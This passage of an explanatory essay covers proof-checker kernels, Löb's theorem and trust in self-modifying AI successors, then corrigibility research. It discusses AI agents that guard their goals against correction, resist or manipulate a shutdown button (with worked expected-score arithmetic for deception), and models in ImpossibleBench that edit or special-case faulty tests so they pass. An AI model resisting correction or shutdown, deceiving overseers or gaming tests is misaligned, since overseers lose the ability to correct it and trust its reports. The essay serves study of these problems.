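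Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had faults like the ones in this list, as Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, points out in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He is calmer about them than someone who reads the list as a reason to distrust machine-checked proofs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) mentions that nobody reported such a fault in the kernel of Lean 3 during its history. Lean 4's kernel is a different program, so the comparison is rough, but Lean 3's record may be partly because no AI system was looking for faults in it.

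The better reply is that searching the kernel for faults like this makes the system stronger. The kernel is small enough for people and models to go through repeatedly, and the developers have responded with extra checks as well as repairs. After each repair, anyone can run old proofs through the corrected kernel, and those that didn't depend on the fault should still pass. De Moura concludes in his postmortem that checking with a second kernel still works, since the Collatz disproof needed two separate faults, but that users must keep both kernels up to date.

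### What a system can't prove about itself

The natural next step is to prove the kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* describes work towards this, using a checker for Lean that is itself written in Lean. Proving that a checker follows Lean's rules could have caught the Collatz fault, but it wouldn't show that the rules are *consistent*, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

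Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any system of rules that can do basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The argument relies on a proof being a finite text, which a computer can store as a number. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, so the system can reason about its own proofs.

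Gödel built a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". If G had a proof, the system could check it and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof. The system can carry out this argument itself, so if it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that G has no proof. That would amount to proving G, which a consistent system cannot do. Proof assistants can also check Gödel's argument, as *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) discusses.

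A system's proof of its own consistency wouldn't be worth much anyway. An inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

Logicians instead prove a system consistent by using a stronger one. *Lean4Lean* cites work by Carneiro showing that Lean is consistent if standard set theory with some added axioms is consistent. Coq's objects come in levels called universes, and allowing more universes makes Coq stronger. According to *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023), specialists generally believe that Coq with up to four extra universes can prove a key result about the soundness of Coq without them. Proving the same result about the stronger version requires a still stronger one, so some assumption always remains.

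Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends the limit from consistency to trust in any particular statement. Write □A for "this system has a proof of A". To trust its own proofs of A, the system would have to prove □A → A, meaning that if it has a proof of A, then A is true. Löb showed that it can do so only if it can already prove A:

1. Build a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → A, in the same way as Gödel's G.
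2. Suppose L has a proof. The system then proves □L → A. It can also check the proof of L, so it proves □L. Together these give a proof of A. The system can carry out this argument, so it proves □L → □A.
3. If the system also proves □A → A, it can combine the two and prove □L → A.
4. But that is equivalent to L, so L now has a proof.
5. The system can check this proof, which gives it □L. With step 3, it follows that A.

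If A is a contradiction, □A → A means that the system is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes Löb's theorem as saying that a proof system can show that any proof it has of A would be correct only if it can already prove A.

### Accepting a successor only on proof

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this result to an AI system that builds its own successor. Suppose an agent controls the valves of a water tank that must never overflow. It takes an action only if it has a proof, in some system T, that the action is safe. It now considers handing the valves to a faster agent that follows the same rule and also uses T. It could reason like this:

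1. The successor takes an action b only if T has a proof that b is safe.
2. So if the successor takes b, such a proof exists.
3. So b is safe.

The last step requires □(b is safe) → (b is safe). By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent's own rule therefore prevents it from approving a successor, even a safe one, on the general ground that the successor's proofs are sound. It would have to work through the successor's possible actions one by one.

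The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, points out that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore can't check every action in advance. It has to judge the successor in general terms, and Löb's theorem blocks the most obvious way of doing so.

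The agent faces the same difficulty when it edits its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent can't even confirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. The paper suggests letting the new agent think but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code an agent may rewrite.

### Weaker successors and less certain ones

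A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound, so an agent could accept a successor that relies on a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that T₀'s proofs are sound, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The chain stops there, after three handovers. Starting with a stronger system makes the chain longer, but each generation can still prove less than the one before, even though it is supposed to be an improvement.

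*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead drops one of the theorem's conditions, so its agents don't always know whether they know something. This blocks step 2 of Löb's argument, in which the system checks its own proof and concludes that it has one. Such limited self-knowledge may be realistic for people, but it is less natural for a computer, which can store each proof and look it up.

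Another approach uses probability, which lets a system be nearly sure of itself without being certain. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. It considers a sentence equivalent to "this system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the system gave it 0.3, the sentence would be true and 0.3 would be too low, while 0.7 would make it false and be too high. In their logic, the system gives it exactly 0.5 and remains uncertain which side of one half its own probability is on. The system avoids the contradiction because it can describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

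*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers an estimator that revises its estimates when it meets new arguments. If the estimator trusted itself, it would raise its estimate of X on learning that a good argument exists for a large value of X, even before seeing the argument. The paper suggests that this kind of self-trust is plausible, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to a judgement that the estimator can later revise.

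Escaping Löb's theorem isn't enough to show that an agent has good reason to trust its successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and sketch some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They assume that how well an agent does depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how its program works. Any plan in which the agent modifies itself then scores no better than a plan with the same behaviour and no modification. So an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself.

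Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single decision settles everything, so no later version of the agent has to be trusted. A more realistic agent decides one step at a time, and it can settle for a worse outcome than it could have had. Suppose it chooses between a green button and a red one twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better by pressing red now, even though green twice would pay more. To rule out such cases, the theorem for this agent assumes that its decisions already fit together well. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to derive.

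### Proof and evidence together

Löb's theorem limits agents that act only on proof, and MIRI thinks real agents are unlikely to work that way. Developers rely on tests, past experience and what they know of a new model's training to decide whether to use it. A system can judge its successor, or itself, on the same kinds of evidence, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out.

Proof is appealing because small doubts add up over many handovers, just as a 1% error rate per move ruins a long run of the Towers of Hanoi. But an agent that demanded proof would still face some doubt. For example, a proof that a tank won't overflow is no help if the water gauge is broken. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities about that world and on the agent's memory being intact.

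In practice, a system can require proof of something narrower than general trustworthiness. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that may modify themselves only through a small trusted gate. A person, a search program or a language model proposes each change and supplies a proof that it meets a stated condition. Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, to which changes may add new behaviour but must leave existing behaviour unchanged.

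One change gives meaning to expressions that start with a number, which previously had none, so that (2 3 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Existing results such as 1 + 2 = 3 stay the same, so the change has a valid proof and the gate accepts it. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The gate's own conditions can also change, but only through another gate one level up. Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The program never has to prove that all its own proofs are sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent these changes. Amin leaves open which kinds of system and gate can't work together.

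The condition preserves whatever the interpreter already does, including its mistakes. If the interpreter had computed n² as n + n from the start, the gate would reject a fix because it would change existing results.

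## Mistakes in the goal, which a system may not count as mistakes

An AI system with a mistake in its goal may reject a fix, as the interpreter's gate would, because it judges changes by that goal.

Suppose the landscaping firm that wanted the areas of its plots now uses an AI agent, and someone has given the agent the goal of reporting the square of each plot's length as accurately as possible. If the agent finds a line of its code that computes n + n, it has a reason to fix this error of means, because the line gives wrong squares. The squaring is an error of goal, and the agent has no such reason to fix it. Multiplying length by width would give the right area of an oblong plot, but that answer would be an error under the agent's goal because it isn't the square of the length.

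### Why an agent might keep a wrong goal

The general argument has five steps:

1. To correct an error, a system needs a standard by which some results are worse than others.
2. For an agent that pursues a goal, the goal is that standard.
3. False beliefs and faulty code make almost any goal harder to reach, so a capable agent has a reason to fix them.
4. A mistake in the goal doesn't make that goal harder to reach, so the agent may have no reason to fix it.
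5. An agent whose goal changes will stop working towards the old one. By the old goal that is a loss, so the agent has some reason to prevent the change.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, explains the contrast between steps 3 and 5. A system that makes its code more efficient performs better from then on, but one that accidentally changes its goal may behave badly from then on, judged by its original goal. An agent that loves books would therefore guard against any change that might give it the goal of burning them.

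*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had already explained the last step by counting goals. In its example, an AI has three goals that it treats as certain, and a programmer wants to remove one. The AI predicts that blocking the change will lead to a future that serves all three of its present goals, while allowing it will lead to one that serves only two, so it blocks the change.

### Where the steps can fail

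*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* disputes step 4 by objecting to the idea that an intelligent system would stick to a literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that the reading is wrong. Whether this objection works depends on the form of the goal. If the goal is an English sentence that the agent has to interpret, a misreading is a false belief about the sentence, and step 3 gives the agent a reason to correct it. If the goal is a formula that scores outcomes, evidence about what the programmers meant doesn't change the scores. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addresses the second case. The agent it describes can know that its programmers intended a different formula and still give a low score to switching to that formula.

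Omohundro gives three exceptions to step 5. A goal might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system for storing a different goal. A goal might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or a system might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to a rival as a deterrent. The step also assumes that the goal concerns the future. An agent that valued only its present answer would lose nothing if someone changed its goal tomorrow.

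Trained models may not have goals of this kind, since nobody writes a scoring formula into a language model for it to use as it works. *Utility Engineering* (2025) nevertheless found that models' preferences between outcomes fit a consistent scale of value, and fit it more closely in larger models. Omohundro had expected systems to move toward consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones are wasteful. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling between the three cities forever.

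Other results make models' values look less fixed. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tested two small models on ten kinds of value and found that a prompt alone could shift most of them, though a few, such as power and tradition, were hard to shift. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) changed the consequences of an action that would normally be right and measured how often models still chose it. The average rate across twelve models was 32.4%. It was around 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two of the three categories, and fairly low for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. An agent that chose each action for its consequences would have switched, so some of this behaviour looks more like habit than the pursuit of a goal.

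The argument therefore describes current models only loosely. It applies better to agents that plan ahead for a stable purpose, which developers are trying to build when they give agents jobs lasting several days.

### Treating the goal as a guess

Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its goal. It would treat its stated goals as hypotheses about what it should aim for, and its programmers' remarks as evidence.

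Suppose the AI is 90% sure that a planned action is friendly, meaning good for people. The programmers object to nine in ten unfriendly actions and mistakenly object to one in 10,000 friendly ones. In 100,000 such cases, they would object correctly 9,000 times and wrongly 9 times. An objection therefore raises the AI's probability that the action is unfriendly from 10% to 99.9%. The AI has no motive to silence the programmers, because it expects their objections to be informative.

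The proposal also covers mistakes made while building the AI, which Yudkowsky compares to typing errors. Someone who means to type "friendly" but types "frqendly" deletes the q because they never intended it. A bug is a similar accident in turning a programmer's intention into code, and the AI should undo it in the same way. An AI built like this would treat n + n as a slip for n × n even if the plus sign were in its own goal.

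An AI's uncertainty about its goal isn't enough on its own. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that believes its real goal is its programmer's satisfaction with its goals, so it plans to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. The AI now treats the programmer's reactions as the goal itself rather than as evidence about the goal.

In a mailing-list message from June 2002, Yudkowsky added a rule for AIs less intelligent than people. If the programmers are horrified, the AI should assume that they are probably right, even if its own reasoning seems sound. If the AI wrongly defers to them, someone can usually correct the mistake later, which may not be possible if it wrongly refuses. Yudkowsky also tentatively judged that the AI could recognise anything he could imagine going wrong with the design. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper he co-wrote, is much less confident, and says that researchers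 were not even close to a formal account of an agent that understands it might be flawed.

### Paying a system to shut down

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with outside correction. At a minimum, it must:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least report that they have broken
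- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds

Soares and colleagues object to the obvious way of getting this behaviour, which is to penalise deception, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that don't meet the definition of deception. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread.

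Another idea is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward causes trouble. Suppose an agent scores 10 if nobody presses the button and c if someone presses it and the agent shuts down. The chance of a press is 50%. By deceiving its programmers, the agent can reduce that to 10%, but the effort lowers its score for normal work from 10 to 9. Its expected scores are

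behave normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

deceive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Deception has a higher expected score than normal behaviour if c is below 7.75. If the same effort could instead raise the chance of a press to 90%, the expected score would be 0.9 + 0.9c, which is higher than the score for normal behaviour if c is above 10.25. The agent might even do something harmful to get people to press the button.

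Setting c to exactly 10 removes both incentives, because the agent scores the same either way. If the agent can influence the programmers without lowering its score, no other value works. But an agent indifferent to the button has no particular reason to keep it working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets up a more general version of the problem, in which the agent scores nothing if it is shut down but still scores a little in states that people regard as catastrophic.

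Researchers also disagree about what a good agent should do. Soares and colleagues don't want it to cause its own shutdown, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to switch it off.

### When an agent gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to value its off switch. The robot is trying to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

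Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Switching off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action to a person who always decides correctly, it gets 10 when the action is good and 0 instead of −20 when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The person's knowledge adds 2 points to the 7 the robot would expect from acting without asking.

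If the person decides wrongly with probability e in both cases, then asking is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 when e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. So the robot does better by leaving the decision to a person who is wrong 10% of the time, but not to one who is wrong 25% of the time.

The limit falls as the robot becomes more certain. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it asks only if e is below about 2%. If it is completely certain, asking never helps, and any chance of human error makes asking worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that ignoring a person can be the right choice, as with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

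The person's decision also has to depend on whether the action is good. If the robot thinks people press the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 3.5. A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows very little about what people want isn't much use.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent may be uncertain about the details of its goal yet certain about the part that is wrong. Their example is an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent that is already trying to serve the person, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem.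 The paper proposes a way to change any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it.

### A mistake in the part that learns from people

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of what people value. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the type of game to which the off-switch game belongs.)

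In the example above, suppose a programmer leaves out a minus sign, so that the robot counts the loss of 20 as a gain of 20. It now values acting at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. It is still unsure which outcome will follow, but it counts both as good, so it treats any attempt to stop it as a human error. Asking is worth 11 × (1 − e), which is less than 11 for any e above zero, so the robot never asks, and the person loses 20 one time in ten.

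In Carey's own game, 10% of robots have a sign error like this. In half of those cases, the robot treats an outcome worth −50 to the person as worth +54. These cases make up only 5% of the total, but they make the average result negative whatever orders the person gives.

One fix is to program the robot to obey a shutdown order regardless of its estimates. This works until the faulty robot finds a way to avoid situations where someone could give the order. Matching the reward for shutdown to the reward for carrying on doesn't reliably help either. The robot will use the button's parts for something else if that gains it even 0.01 more reward.

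Another proposal is to let the robot act alone only after it has predicted people's choices accurately for a while. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Each time the person chooses the good action, the robot's prediction looks correct. It passes the test and then repeatedly takes the bad action.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that people can verify, much as machine-checked proofs depend on a small kernel. The system would also need some incentive to keep the module, even if its other parts were faulty. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

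### Replies to Carey

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* includes a defence of the original result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The defender argues that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and doubts that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought theirs was an exception. They had left the effects of a wrong model to future work. The defender also considers strict corrigibility undesirable, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless.

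The same article describes other ways the result can fail, even without a programming error. If the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot told to shut down after proposing a bad action may stay on, because it could propose something better in the next round. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this by letting the person reject one action and save the shutdown order for when no action is worth taking. But people find long plans harder to judge, which raises e, and asking them about every small step takes up their time.

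In these cases the robots usually pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to take the action the person rejected. The article suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The robots' behavior is reassuring about systems with a sound basic model of people, but Carey's robot doesn't pause, because its faulty model gives it no reason for doubt.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that even an agent with the right goal may resist shutdown if it knows something the person doesn't. The paper also mentions a design by Nayebi that ranks some aims strictly above others, so that the agent's cooperation doesn't depend on uncertainty about what people want.

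### How trained models respond to correction

*Utility Engineering* tested whether models prefer to keep their present values. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how the model rated them. Larger models tended to rate a future lower when the reversed preference was a strong one, as step 5 would predict. The researchers say this doesn't show that models actively resist correction, and the models they tested are now old.

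Ordinary training also moved one small model's preferences toward those of a simulated citizens' assembly, raising its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training changes a model's weights whether or not the model rates the change highly, so a low rating is an obstacle only if the model can anticipate the training and interfere with it.

Some stated values also survive when models edit themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, and three values recurred in all of them across 54 runs. The study warns that a model can keep stating a value without acting on it.

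Tests of faulty instructions come closer to the errors people make in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that an agent that exploits a faulty scoring rule is often doing exactly what the rule rewards. To see whether models would report such a fault, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a squaring function to return 5 for an input of 2. No correct program can pass, so every pass means the agent followed the tests instead of the specification.

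The instructions told the agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but GPT-5 still passed the altered tests in 54% of one set of realistic tasks. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a particular test, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a way to hand the task to a person, that rate fell to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% when the instructions told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and 1% when they told it to stop at a faulty test.

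These models are from 2025, so the rates may have changed, but the size of the differences suggests that GPT-5 could often detect the conflict and that the instructions largely determined what it did next. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also separates a model's ability to predict what a faulty scorer will accept from its use of that knowledge. It reports that training models to follow instructions seems to strengthen the ability, while safety training can partly suppress its use. A model that can spot a mistake in its scoring rule may therefore report it or exploit it, depending on its training and instructions.
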